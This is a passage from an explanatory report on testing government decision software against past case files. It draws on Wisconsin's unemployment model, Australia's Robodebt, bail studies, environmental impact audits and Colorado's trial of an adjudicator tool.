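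Testing on past case files harms no applicant, because a mistake delays nobody's payment. The U.S. Department of Labor, Stanford University and Colorado planned a research project around this advantage. Zeichner, Perez and colleagues describe training a model on high-quality past decisions in a locked computing environment, then trying it on other historical claims. In Nextgov/FCW's *Labor Department experiments with AI in unemployment systems*, a Labor Department official said the goal was to learn how such models behave, not to build one for actual use. Privacy is still a concern because the files contain information about wages, illnesses and accusations, which is why the locked environment matters.

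Vetting the answers takes a lot of expert time, but the agency does most of that work only once. The agency can then run each new version of the software on the same files for little more than the cost of computing, so it is practical to retest before every update.

A backtest tests the software and the current process on the same cases, so neither gets an easier mix of files. The agency already has its adjudicators' answers in the archive and can score them against the vetted answers.

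If the software makes more serious mistakes than adjudicators did on last year's ordinary claims, the agency has a good reason not to use it on next year's. A good score is weaker evidence for using it, because several kinds of flaws in a test can make software look better than it is.

### The procedure

A sound backtest has six steps:

1. Restore each file to what it contained on the day of the decision.
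2. Apply the rules in force that day. A system that applies this year's age limits to a 2024 case will get some answers wrong even if it reads the current law perfectly.
3. Train the software on earlier cases and test it on later ones, since in real use it will always face cases newer than its training data.
4. Compare both the software's answer and the adjudicator's original decision with the vetted answer.
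5. Count wrongful approvals and wrongful denials separately, for each type of case and each group of applicants.
6. Have experts read files from every kind of disagreement and work out what went wrong.

Many developers skip the third step and divide the cases at random, which can inflate the score. Wisconsin's records, for example, covered 717,404 people, with about four decisions per person. In a random split, the software would often be trained on one of a claimant's decisions and tested on another. It could then score well partly by recognizing the claimant's circumstances. Splitting by date reduces this problem, and keeping all of a person's cases on one side of the split removes it.

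To illustrate the last two steps, suppose an agency tests software on 2,000 vetted files. The applicant qualifies in 1,400 of them and doesn't in the other 600.

| Vetted answer | Both right | Only software right | Only adjudicator right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifies | 1,246 | 84 | 28 | 42 | 1,400 |
| Does not qualify | 510 | 18 | 48 | 24 | 600 |

The adjudicators made 168 mistakes and the software made 142, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The software made fewer wrongful denials than the adjudicators (70 versus 126) but more wrongful approvals (72 versus 42), and both of these differences are too large to be due to chance.

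Experts would then read the 28 files where only the software wrongly denied someone. They might find that 20 of those applicants had written in Spanish, which would point to a translation fault that the developer could fix. They would also read the 48 files where only the software wrongly approved someone, and some of the 66 where the software and the adjudicators were both wrong. If a vague form caused both errors, the agency should rewrite it.

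Published backtests of benefits decisions are hard to find. Zeichner and colleagues described their design before they had results. The 2025 test of CommentNEPA, the federal tool for sorting public comments, was a true backtest, but it was small and the tool doesn't make decisions. The best-documented test of software that affected payments is an older one from Wisconsin.

### Wisconsin's unemployment model

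When Wisconsin's unemployment agency can't confirm that a claimant is eligible, it puts a hold on the claim. Processing stops until an employee gathers the facts and removes the hold or denies the claim. On November 28, 2020, 65,348 people were waiting on 98,915 holds, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *State of Wisconsin FY 2020-21 Single Audit* (2022).

The agency hired Google and SpringML to build a model that predicted whether each open hold could be removed and gave a confidence score. They trained it on 2,945,120 holds that staff had resolved between January 2019 and the start of November 2020. Every week, staff ran all the open holds through the model and chose a batch to remove. They calculated a projected error rate for the batch and asked managers to approve it. The other holds stayed in place for an employee to review. The model could not deny a claim.

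At the end of December 2020, the agency announced that it had cleared its backlog. The model was nicknamed "Judy the Super Adjudicator". Ho and colleagues quote an official who said that it had learned from four million claims decided by people, and that "it made no mistakes", but they add that it is unclear what "no mistakes" meant. The four million figure looks too high, because the agency told auditors that the training data consisted of the 2.9 million hold decisions, and a claim can have several holds.

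The agency's own projections contradict the plain meaning of the phrase. Between December 2020 and June 2021, the projected error rates ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. In the week of December 11 to 18 alone, the agency removed 45,913 holds with projected error rates between 22.7% and 23.7%, which implies 10,400 to 10,900 mistaken removals. Not every mistaken removal led to a wrongful payment, because a claim could have a second hold, for example. But the auditors thought some ineligible people had probably been paid.

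People paid by mistake could usually keep the money, because Wisconsin law bars the state from collecting overpayments caused by the agency's own errors. The model's mistakes cost the public more than they cost claimants, who were better off than the people Michigan's MiDAS had falsely accused of fraud. During a crisis, an agency could reasonably choose to pay some ineligible people in order to pay many eligible ones sooner. Wisconsin's managers made that choice knowingly, because they saw each batch's projected error rate before approving it. But they had never set a maximum error rate for approving a batch.

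The agency was right to compare the model with staff decisions from November 2020, after the training period had ended. However, it treated those decisions as correct without having anyone check them. The audit also describes the comparison as covering "holds removed in November 2020". If that excluded the holds staff had kept, the test couldn't have shown how often the model would remove a hold that should have stayed.

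The greater failure was in monitoring the model after its November test. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Report 21-23* (2021) had already criticized this monitoring, finding that the agency had relied on that test ever since and had no adequate way to check whether the model was still accurate. The projected error rates didn't provide that check, because staff calculated them from the model's confidence scores and the same November results.

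The agency disagreed, arguing that nothing had happened that would require retraining and that newer data would make the model worse because it would include holds the model itself had removed. That is a sound objection to retraining on those holds, but the auditors had asked only for monitoring. Employees could have monitored the model by taking a random sample of the removed holds and investigating each one from the beginning. With an error rate near 23%, a sample of about 1,700 holds, or 1% of the 169,257 the model removed over those months, would have given a margin of error of two percentage points.

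The agency also doubted that a small sample of recent holds would be more accurate than the tests it had already done. A sample of 1,700 would have been much smaller than the training data, but it would have measured how often the model's actual removals were wrong, which the earlier tests had not done.

Agency staff in Wisconsin said regular quality control reviews had found more errors by the agency since the model came into use. This doesn't prove that the model was responsible, because the state had also hired many new employees and taken on several new federal programs. For these reviews, the agency investigated only 162 denied claims that year, although federal rules required at least 192.

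### Why Wisconsin's error rates can't be compared with the federal quality score

Ho and colleagues mention an error rate of 29% to 33% on the federal quality measure for unemployment decisions. The model's projected error rate was 26.8% in its worst batch, but the two figures measure different things, so the lower one doesn't show that the model was more accurate than human staff.

The federal measure penalizes poor fact-finding and explanations, while the model's rate counts only wrong outcomes. People re-examined files to produce the federal figure, while Wisconsin's is a projection. Any flaw in the November test would also affect every later projection.

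The cases differed too. The agency could remove the holds the model was most confident about and leave the rest to its staff. Staff left with mostly difficult claims could make more mistakes than the model even if they were better at every kind of claim.

For a fair comparison, Wisconsin would have needed a random sample of all its holds, with a vetted answer, the model's result, and the staff's result for each one. It could then have compared the model with the staff on the holds that the model would have cleared.

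### Robodebt, and what a simple backtest would have shown

Wisconsin did test its model before using it. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a far simpler calculation, and testing it on a few hundred past cases would probably have exposed the fault.

Centrelink, Australia's welfare service, pays people every two weeks and reduces the payment if they earn money during that time. To find overpayments, its staff compared the earnings people had reported with income data from the tax office. They found about 300,000 discrepancies a year but could investigate only about 20,000. In the cases they investigated, staff could use legal powers to get pay information from employers.

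In July 2016, Centrelink moved much of this work online and planned about 783,000 reviews a year, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). The system automatically sent people notices, and they had to supply details of their earnings themselves, sometimes from years earlier. If they didn't reply or left gaps, the system spread the income recorded by the tax office evenly over the fortnights of the job.

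Averaging income can produce a debt that a person doesn't owe. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a full benefit is $600 a fortnight, the first $150 of earnings doesn't count, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A shop employs a casual worker all year. For half the year, she earns $1,600 a fortnight and doesn't claim benefits. For the other half, the shop gives her no shifts, so she truthfully reports earning nothing and gets the full benefit.

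| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,600 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $275 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $325 |

She earned $20,800 over 26 fortnights, an average of $800 a fortnight. On that figure, her benefit should have fallen by half of $650, or $325, each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate a debt of $4,225, although she owed nothing. At first, the system also automatically added a 10% recovery fee for people who didn't respond, which would raise her bill to $4,647.50.

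Averaging is accurate for people with steady jobs, such as someone who earned $800 every fortnight, but it fails for many of those most likely to need benefits between jobs. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Michigan made a similar mistake when MiDAS averaged wages over a quarter.

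Glenn describes a woman who had studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013. The system calculated that she owed $4,386.09. She had trouble getting payslips, partly because one employer had closed. While she was disputing the debt, a debt collector demanded the full amount. An employee later recalculated the debt by hand and reduced it to $507.55.

Centrelink could have found this problem in its own past cases. Where staff had obtained pay records from employers, it had both the tax office's total and the earnings for each fortnight. Officials could have hidden the fortnightly figures, run the averaging method, and compared the result with the debt staff had calculated. Breaking the results down by how much people's earnings varied would have shown where the errors came from. The test would have shown that the method produced debts people didn't owe, but it couldn't have predicted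 the error rate across all 783,000 reviews, because staff had picked those 20,000 cases for their high risk.

The department ran a pilot in 2015, and its staff then applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. This was a poor guide to the automated system because everyone who responded during the manual phase had spoken to a compliance officer, who could listen to explanations and enter the right figures. Glenn also notes that the manual cases were generally higher-risk than the ones that followed, so more of the later discrepancies may not have been real debts.

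Glenn was satisfied that the system's debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made the decision. By that standard, the original bill of $4,386.09 was accurate too. A backtest limits the software to what was known at the time, but here the department lacked the payslips because it had stopped asking employers for them. To test the whole process, the department should have compared each bill with what the person actually owed and counted the missing payslips as a fault.

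A backtest would have given officials evidence in 2015 that averaging produced wrong debts, but someone with the power to stop the scheme would still have had to act on it. Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he warned in 2017 about averaging. A Senate committee recommended calculating debts from actual fortnightly earnings, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*. But the government kept raising debts based only on averages until November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. The commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the legal rules for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by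 APRA, Australia's banking regulator.

### Information from after the decision

Robodebt's records were missing facts, but old files more often contain facts that were added after the decision. Suppose staff enter a certain code only after they deny a claim. Software that reads the code will predict denials almost perfectly in a backtest and then fail on new claims, which don't have the code yet. This problem is called leakage. It can be much harder to spot if, for example, a clerk filed a doctor's letter from an applicant's appeal with her original papers.

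Many agencies can't reliably restore a case file to what it contained on the day of the decision by deleting everything dated later. When the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau tried to check three of the state's reports on how quickly it decided unemployment claims, the unemployment agency couldn't reproduce its own figures. It hadn't kept the supporting records, and the data on a claim can change as staff take further action. An agency with a database like this may not know what an adjudicator saw on a given day in 2020. It can start saving a dated copy of each file now and build its backtest from those copies in a year or so.

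For older files, an agency can look for leakage by giving the software only the administrative codes and dates, without any facts about the claim. If the software still gets most answers right, those codes probably reveal the decision. Experts should also read a sample of the software's correct answers and check whether it could have reached them from what was known at the time.

The right cutoff for a past case file depends on what the software will do. By the day of a decision, an unemployment file contains the adjudicator's questions and the replies. The test can fairly include these if the software will only recommend an outcome. If the software will also gather facts, the test should cut off the file before the first question. Even then, the full file has replies only to the questions that people asked, so the test can't supply a reply if the software asks a better one.

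### When a model has already seen the answers

A language model may have been trained on a published decision and have memorized the result. This is a serious risk for court rulings and environmental impact statements, which are often online. The risk is much smaller for unemployment and food-aid files, which are confidential, although published appeals can describe the same cases.

The best way to keep a model from recalling or looking up the published answer is to test it on cases decided after its training data ends, with web search turned off. Newer models have newer training data, so the agency has to keep adding recent cases. The agency can also alter the facts of a published case. If a ruling depended on a worker giving notice before she quit, a tester can remove the notice and change the names. A model that still gives the published answer is probably repeating it from its training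 data.

An agency can also spoil a test by using it too often. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a system on the same 865 files. Each version is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The best one will score about 92% by luck, and the developer will choose it. In practice the versions will share many mistakes, so the effect will usually be smaller. The agency can avoid this problem by keeping a separate set of files that the developer never sees and using them only once, for the final decision.

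### When the past stops resembling the present

Rules, applicants and data all change over time, which is known as drift. Wisconsin's agency defended its model by saying that retraining might be necessary after a change in law, policy or its computer systems, and that none had occurred. But applicants can change while the law stays the same. Before the pandemic, an employer who didn't answer the agency's letters may have been careless or hostile, but in April 2020 it may have been a restaurant that had closed. A model trained on cases from 2019 could therefore be wrong about unresponsive employers a year later.

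The wide range in Wisconsin's weekly error rates isn't evidence of drift. Staff chose a new batch of holds each week, and a batch with more doubtful holds would have a higher projected rate even if the model and the applicants hadn't changed.

An agency can measure past drift by backtesting a model on cases from successive periods. It might train the model on claims up to December 2019, then test it on each quarter's claims from January 2020 onward. If the error rate stays near 6% for two quarters and then rises to 11%, the model needs a fresh check at least every six months. An archive that includes 2020 is especially valuable because the agency can see how a model trained on quiet months would have handled that year's surge in claims. This test can't show how the model would handle a different kind of crisis, so the agency still has to check a sample of the model's decisions after it goes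 into use.

### Testing new rules on invented cases

A new law has no past cases to test on. H.R. 1, the 2025 budget law, changed who can get food aid through SNAP. The program generally limits adults without young children to three months of benefits in three years unless they work, or take part in a work program, for 80 hours a month. The law raised the upper age for this limit from 54 to 64. It also ended exemptions for veterans, homeless people, young adults who had been in foster care, and parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. Software trained on decisions from 2024 would give the wrong answer for many of these people.

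Policy experts can instead invent cases, concentrating them around the points where the answer should change. For example, they might vary an applicant's age (54, 55, 64 or 65), youngest child (none, aged 13 or aged 14), monthly work hours (79 or 80) and medical fitness for work (fit or unfit). That gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, few enough for the experts to answer every one.

If no other exemption applies, the old rules would end benefits after three months in one of the 48 cases, the fit 54-year-old who has no children and works 79 hours. The new rules would end them in six. Software that still followed the old rules would therefore get 43 of the 48 cases (90%) right, but it would get all five cases changed by the law wrong. The agency should report those five separately and require the software to get all of them right.

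Invented cases test whether software applies a rule correctly, but they can't predict its error rate on real applications. Nobody chose the 48 cases to resemble the caseload, and real applicants rarely state their hours so clearly. The experts may also misread a new law in the same way the software's developers did.

To make the test more realistic, experts can take old SNAP files and decide them again under the new rules. Some files will lack facts that the new rules require. In 2024, for example, a caseworker often had no reason to ask a 60-year-old how many hours she worked. If her hours are missing, the correct answer is "not enough information", and software that makes a decision anyway fails the test.

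The agency should also have people decide the first real applications under the new rules, then vet those cases and use them as its next test set. Wisconsin was similarly cautious in 2020, when it didn't let its model clear holds for people in the new federal program for the self-employed and gig workers, because the program had too little history.

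## What if the outcome of a past case was never observed?

A backtest needs a correct answer for every old case, but sometimes the agency's own decision kept anyone from learning it. Suppose a state lends money to small businesses and wants software that predicts which will repay. The state knows what happened to the firms it approved, but nobody knows whether the firms it refused would have repaid.

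Researchers call this problem selective labels, where a "label" is the recorded outcome of a case. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Loan officers chose the firms that looked safest, so the firms with known outcomes aren't a random sample. A model that predicts well for those firms could predict badly for the rest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved borrowers misstate how accurate and fair a lending model is for all applicants. Medicine has a closely related problem, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. Doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already seem ill, so they may never learn that a screening tool missed someone they sent home.

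The missing outcomes also affect officials. A loan officer will hear about it if they approve a bad firm, but not if they refuse a good one. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* suggests that this imbalance may push people toward harsher decisions.

Retraining software only on the cases it approved can make things worse. In a simple example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model approves only one type of applicant, and all the approved applicants turn out well. Each retraining favors the most extreme setting available, and the model never gets any evidence about the other applicants.

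### Eligibility and prediction

Many benefits decisions have a milder version of this problem. A family either met the income limit for food aid or didn't, whatever the agency decided. But people can observe whether a quarry pollutes a river only if the agency lets the company dig, and nobody can observe whether a claimant would have found work after a training course that the agency refused to fund. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also distinguishes between outcomes that exist for everyone but stay hidden for people who were refused, and outcomes that occur only after approval.

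If the question is whether an applicant met the rules, qualified reviewers can decide the case again from the file. The main obstacle is that denied applicants' files often contain less information. A caseworker who finds one disqualifying fact may stop there and never ask about rent or medical costs. An applicant who missed her interview may not have submitted pay stubs. Reviewers then have to contact the applicant, as investigators do for sampled unemployment denials, or label the case "not enough information".

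### Re-deciding a sample of denials

Suppose an agency tests a system on 20,000 past denials, and the system would have approved 2,000 of them. Without further evidence, the agency can't tell how many of those 2,000 denials were wrongful. The system could be correcting 2,000 mistakes, making 2,000 new ones, or doing some mix of the two.

The agency picks 100 of the 2,000 files at random and has experts decide them again without seeing either answer. They find 70 of the applicants eligible, which suggests that about 1,400 of the 2,000 were. The margin of error is nine percentage points, so the 95% range is roughly 1,220 to 1,580. Re-deciding 400 files instead of 100 would halve the margin.

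Files with too little information to judge widen the range of the estimate. If the experts found 70 applicants eligible and 20 ineligible but couldn't decide the other 10, the eligible share of the sample could be from 70% to 80%. The estimated number of eligible applicants would then range from 1,400 to 1,600, before allowing for sampling error. The agency shouldn't drop the 10 undecided files, because people with missing papers may differ from the other applicants.

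The experts should also sample the 18,000 denials that the system would repeat. If 5 of 100 were wrongful, that group would contain about 900 more wrongful denials (roughly 300 to 2,000). The system would then correct about 1,400 of 2,300 wrongful denials, or 61%, while wrongly approving about 600 people. To complete the comparison, the agency would also have to check past approvals that the system would deny.

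Expert answers are weaker when experts have to predict an outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies cases in which treatment decisions determined whether anyone could observe a patient's recovery. It uses experts' guesses about what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect. Experts can apply the law to the facts in a benefits file, but they may be wrong about a patient's recovery even with a complete file.

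### Comparing a model with the most lenient officials

For predictions, Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution to the problem of missing outcomes and tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Their method, called contraction, relies on some officials approving more cases than others. In the standard example, bail, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the court can observe whether the defendant misses his court date only if he is released.

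Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. A lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 80 |
| Lenient judge, then the model detains 200 more | 700 | 60 |

A researcher gets the last row by having the model rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and removing the 200 riskiest. The court knows what happened to the remaining 700, because the lenient judge released all of them. The model's choices lead to 60 missed court dates, compared with 80 for the strict judge at the same release rate.

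The method works even if judges use information the model lacks, such as how a defendant behaved in court. Its first requirement is that cases are assigned to judges at random. If the lenient judge got lower-risk defendants, the model would look better than it is.

The other difficulty is that the last row shows the combined result of the model and the lenient judge, because the 100 people she detained stay detained. Suppose the model on its own would have released 40 of those 100 and only 660 of the 900 she released, and that 55 of the 660 missed court. Nobody knows how many of the 40 would have missed court, so the model's total could be anywhere from 55 to 95, which might be better or worse than the strict judge's 80.

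A more lenient judge's record leaves less uncertainty. If she releases 900 of 1,000 people and 135 miss court, between 135 and 235 would have missed court had she released everyone. The strict judge's record gives a range of 80 to 380. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves, under stated conditions, that the most lenient official gives the best lower limit. But even the lenient judge's record can't be used to test a model that would release more than 90% of defendants.

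### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied similar reasoning to 758,027 bail decisions in New York City. They trained a model on released defendants, using information such as charges and criminal records, and tested it on cases left out of the training data. They also grouped judges by leniency and compared the stricter groups' decisions with the model's decisions on the most lenient group's cases.

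In simulations, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In the New York data, "crime" mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that state law required judges to consider.

These headline figures depend on a stronger assumption than contraction does. The model would release some people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would behave by looking at similar defendants whom judges released. If judges had jailed people for good reasons that don't appear in the data, the simulation would overstate the model's advantage. The researchers tested how large such hidden differences would have to be to change their conclusion and still found gains. The comparison with lenient judges also supported the model, but neither check tested it in a working court.

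The idea that an agency can use differences between officials to evaluate software on old cases comes from these two studies. Benefits offices could sometimes apply it. Social Security, for example, has assigned nearly all new disability claims to the next available examiner. It will seldom work in permitting, because one planner may handle a whole neighborhood and large projects have little in common.

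### Work since the bail study

Lenient officials' records can't supply the missing outcomes for a type of case that every official refuses. If every judge detains defendants accused of threatening a witness, for example, no judge's records will show what those defendants would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) proposes treating such agreement as evidence of the right answer when it probably comes from expertise. This could teach a model what experienced people already know, but a prejudice shared by all the judges would produce the same agreement.

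Another approach is to report a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends stating how much the unseen cases could plausibly differ from the observed ones and calculating the results within those limits. For example, if 10% of approved borrowers default and similar-looking refused applicants might be up to twice as risky, the refused applicants' default rate is between 10% and 20%. The agency can then check whether the software is still worth using at 20%. Assumptions are still needed in more recent theory. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when officials know more than the data records, researchers can generally establish only part of the answer.

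Ashesh Rambachan estimated from the same 758,027 New York City decisions that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That is a share of judges, so it doesn't mean that software would be 20% more accurate. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the near-random assignment of judges in the city to correct for the missing outcomes. Their corrected model was more accurate than an uncorrected one and eliminated discrimination by their measure.

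A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favorable to software. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied a score that rates defendants' risk from their age and criminal history. The court randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw the score and its recommendation. The judge still made every decision, so release itself was not randomized.

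This design can measure whether advice reduces mistakes, even though the detained defendants' outcomes remain unknown. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with advice and 1,000 without, and the judge releases 750 people in each group. Of those released, 90 miss court in the group without advice and 80 in the group with it. Because the groups are alike, about the same number in each would miss court if everyone were released. The advice therefore led the judge to detain about 10 more people who would have missed court and release about 10 more who would have appeared, for a total of about 20 fewer mistakes.

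In the real trial, which had 1,891 cases in the interim data, the advice produced no significant improvement. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 25% when the judge had. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the score alone would have tended to do worse than the judge, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who would not have offended if released without it. A language model also did worse than the judge.

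These results don't contradict the New York study, because the Dane County score was a simple formula using a few facts, while the New York model was trained on hundreds of thousands of cases. But they show why an agency can't rely on a simulation of a different tool in a different court. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the Dane County method as an improvement on the rules of thumb that people now use when outcomes are missing.

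### Predicted and actual environmental effects

Environmental reviews contain many predictions, such as how loud a road will be or whether a mine will harm fish. Agencies rarely refuse a project outright. More often, the developer changes the design or withdraws the application. If the developer moves a road half a mile away from a salmon stream, a later fish count can't show how the original route would have affected the fish.

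People seldom check an impact assessment's predictions, even after the project is finished. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from a professional body in Australia and New Zealand, says only a handful of studies have done so, with mixed results. Assessments rarely miss an effect altogether, but they often overestimate or underestimate it.

One of the larger checks is *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, a British study from 2000. Wood, Dipper and Jones visited sites, interviewed people and read documents to check 865 predictions for 28 projects.

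| Result | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 |
| Inaccurate | 105 |
| Impossible to check | 377 |

About 79% of the 488 predictions that the researchers could check were accurate or nearly so. For the full set, including the predictions they could not check, the figure would be between 44%, if all the unchecked ones were wrong, and 88%, if they were all right. The study included only projects that had received planning permission, so it provides no evidence about refused projects.

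Economic predictions have the same problem, and they often help a project win approval. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the predicted and actual economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia and found that the mines fell short of what their developers had promised. The paper also notes that people rarely monitor or audit these benefits.

Protective measures make predictions harder to score. Suppose a review predicts that herons will abandon their nests if construction continues through spring. The agency orders a pause and the herons stay. The prediction may have been right, but nobody saw what would have happened without the pause. Storey notes in *Towards increasing the utility of follow up in Canadian EA* that follow-up programs under Canada's 1992 assessment law have to consider both whether predictions were accurate and whether protective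 measures worked.

### Which parts of permitting can an agency backtest?

An agency can still test software on the permitting questions that people could answer at the time.

| Question | Can a backtest answer it? | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Was the application complete? | Yes | Experts check the first version submitted |
| Did the drawings meet a measurable rule? | Yes | Experts measure the same drawings |
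| Did the project need a full environmental review? | Mostly | Experts apply the criteria to the project description |
| Did a finished project have the predicted effects? | Partly | Measurements at the site, if anyone took them |
| Would a refused or redesigned project have caused harm? | No | Nobody can observe it |

The agency needs the original drawings to answer the first two questions. Its archive may have only the approved set, in which the architect has already fixed the mistakes that the software is supposed to find.

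The level of review is harder because it depends partly on a prediction. Experts can check whether a project fits an exempt category and whether it lies in a protected wetland, but they can't always tell from a short description whether its effects would have been significant. The test should also withhold any studies that the agency commissioned after choosing the level of review.

A high score on the questions in the first three rows would justify using software to check forms and drawings, but it wouldn't show that the software can decide which power line is safe to build.

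### Random audits and random approvals

Tax agencies also have a selective labels problem. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited only suspicious returns, it would learn nothing about the errors in the others. It therefore also audits a random sample of returns, which it uses to estimate part of the gap between taxes owed and taxes paid on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts the whole gap at 15% of taxes owed, or $496 billion a year, for 2014 to 2016.

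The same sample could be used to test software that selects returns for audit, because the sample includes returns that the software would not have selected. The IRS has piloted AI for selecting audits, but GAO found that the agency had not documented key parts of the system.

Random audits can still produce wrong findings. IRS examiners miss some unreported income, so the agency uses a statistical technique to adjust the audit results upward, which nearly doubles them, according to GAO. A benefits agency's random audits could similarly miss facts that claimants and employers hide.

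The quality control reviews in food aid and unemployment insurance already work much like random audits. Such audits can establish whether an applicant qualified, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan. To learn that, an agency would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose 1,000 firms score just below the cutoff for a small loan, and the agency approves 50 of them at random. If 40 repay, about 80% of the whole group would probably have repaid, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. The result wouldn't apply to firms with much lower scores.

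People can reasonably object to both methods. A random audit takes an honest person's time and worries her when nobody suspects her of anything. It also uses staff who could be examining riskier cases, which is a bigger problem when an agency is short of people. The IRS lost more than 25,000 employees in 2025, including about 3,600 tax examiners, and revenue from audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). An agency can reduce the burden by keeping the sample small, checking its own records before contacting anyone, and making clear that selection doesn't imply suspicion.

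Random approvals are harder to justify because they treat similar people differently and may harm others. An official who finds that a family doesn't meet the legal requirements for a benefit usually can't pay it for research. An agency also shouldn't approve a quarry at random to see whether it pollutes a town's water, since the residents never agreed to the experiment. Random approvals are easier to defend when the law leaves a choice, officials are truly unsure, and any harm would be small and reversible. The best case may be a training program with 500 places and 800 equally qualified applicants. The program has to turn away 300 people anyway, and a lottery gives everyone the same chance and lets the agency measure what the training achieved.

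## Does a system that passes on past cases work in daily use?

Even a good test on past cases measures only the software's answers. Results in daily use also depend on how staff use the software, how applicants respond to it, and whether new cases resemble old ones. Careful projects in Colorado and Amsterdam had promising results on past cases that did not hold up in fuller tests.

### The Colorado trial

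Magesh and colleagues ran a randomized trial of Colorado's tool for unemployment adjudicators, which suggests topics to follow up and drafts questions about them. Because claims data had to stay inside the state's computing environment, they used small versions of Llama 3, an older language model. They trained the question-drafting model on 46,000 examples from claims handled by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced.

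Eight adjudicators took part. The researchers drew 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs, leaving out any that the eight had originally worked on. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Adjudicators handled ten claims a week and switched conditions every week, with their starting condition assigned at random. This let the researchers compare each adjudicator's work with and without the tool, which mattered because adjudicators differed so much. They collected 788 drafts.

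Six senior staff, mostly from the state's quality assurance team, then compared drafts for the same claim in pairs, without knowing where each had come from. For each pair, they judged which draft would be better to send. They made 1,598 comparisons, including these:

| Comparison | Result | Comparisons | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone or the questions originally sent | Tool 54%, original 31% | 90 | 0.1 |
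| Adjudicators without the tool or the questions originally sent | Adjudicators 56%, original 26% | 105 | 0.001 |
| Adjudicators with the tool or without it | No clear preference | 750 | 0.37 |
| Adjudicators with the tool or the tool alone | Adjudicators with the tool | 202 | Below 0.001 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a preference at least this strong if reviewers had no real preference. The tool's advantage over the original questions is suggestive but not established at the usual cutoff of 0.05.

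The tool didn't save time either. Adjudicators finished a draft four seconds sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p=0.8). They were slightly quicker on easy claims, but on complicated ones editing took up the time they had saved. They also asked more questions with the tool, an average of 4.3 instead of 3.8, which gives claimants and employers more to answer.

Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, although only four thought it saved them time. A state that relied on a satisfaction survey would probably have adopted it. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the project, refers in *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims* to "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions in Colorado", but the trial found no such effect.

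### Why the original questions were easy to beat

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the tool seemed better than the old questions but didn't help adjudicators in the trial. The eight participants may have been more skilled than the people who first handled the claims, since managers helped choose them. They also worked in better conditions, with no backlog and with the relevant facts on one screen. Finally, they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect.

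All three explanations fit the second row of the table. The tool alone beat the original questions by 23 percentage points, but adjudicators working without the tool beat the original questions by 30. If Colorado had compared the tool only with its archive, it would have credited the software with an improvement that its staff could make without it. To avoid this mistake, an agency needs a control group that does the same work at the same time and under the same conditions, but without the software.

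The trial's design could also have hidden a benefit. An adjudicator who saw a good question during a week with the tool could have reused it the next week without the tool, which would make the results of the two conditions more similar. And with only eight adjudicators, the trial could have missed a small effect.

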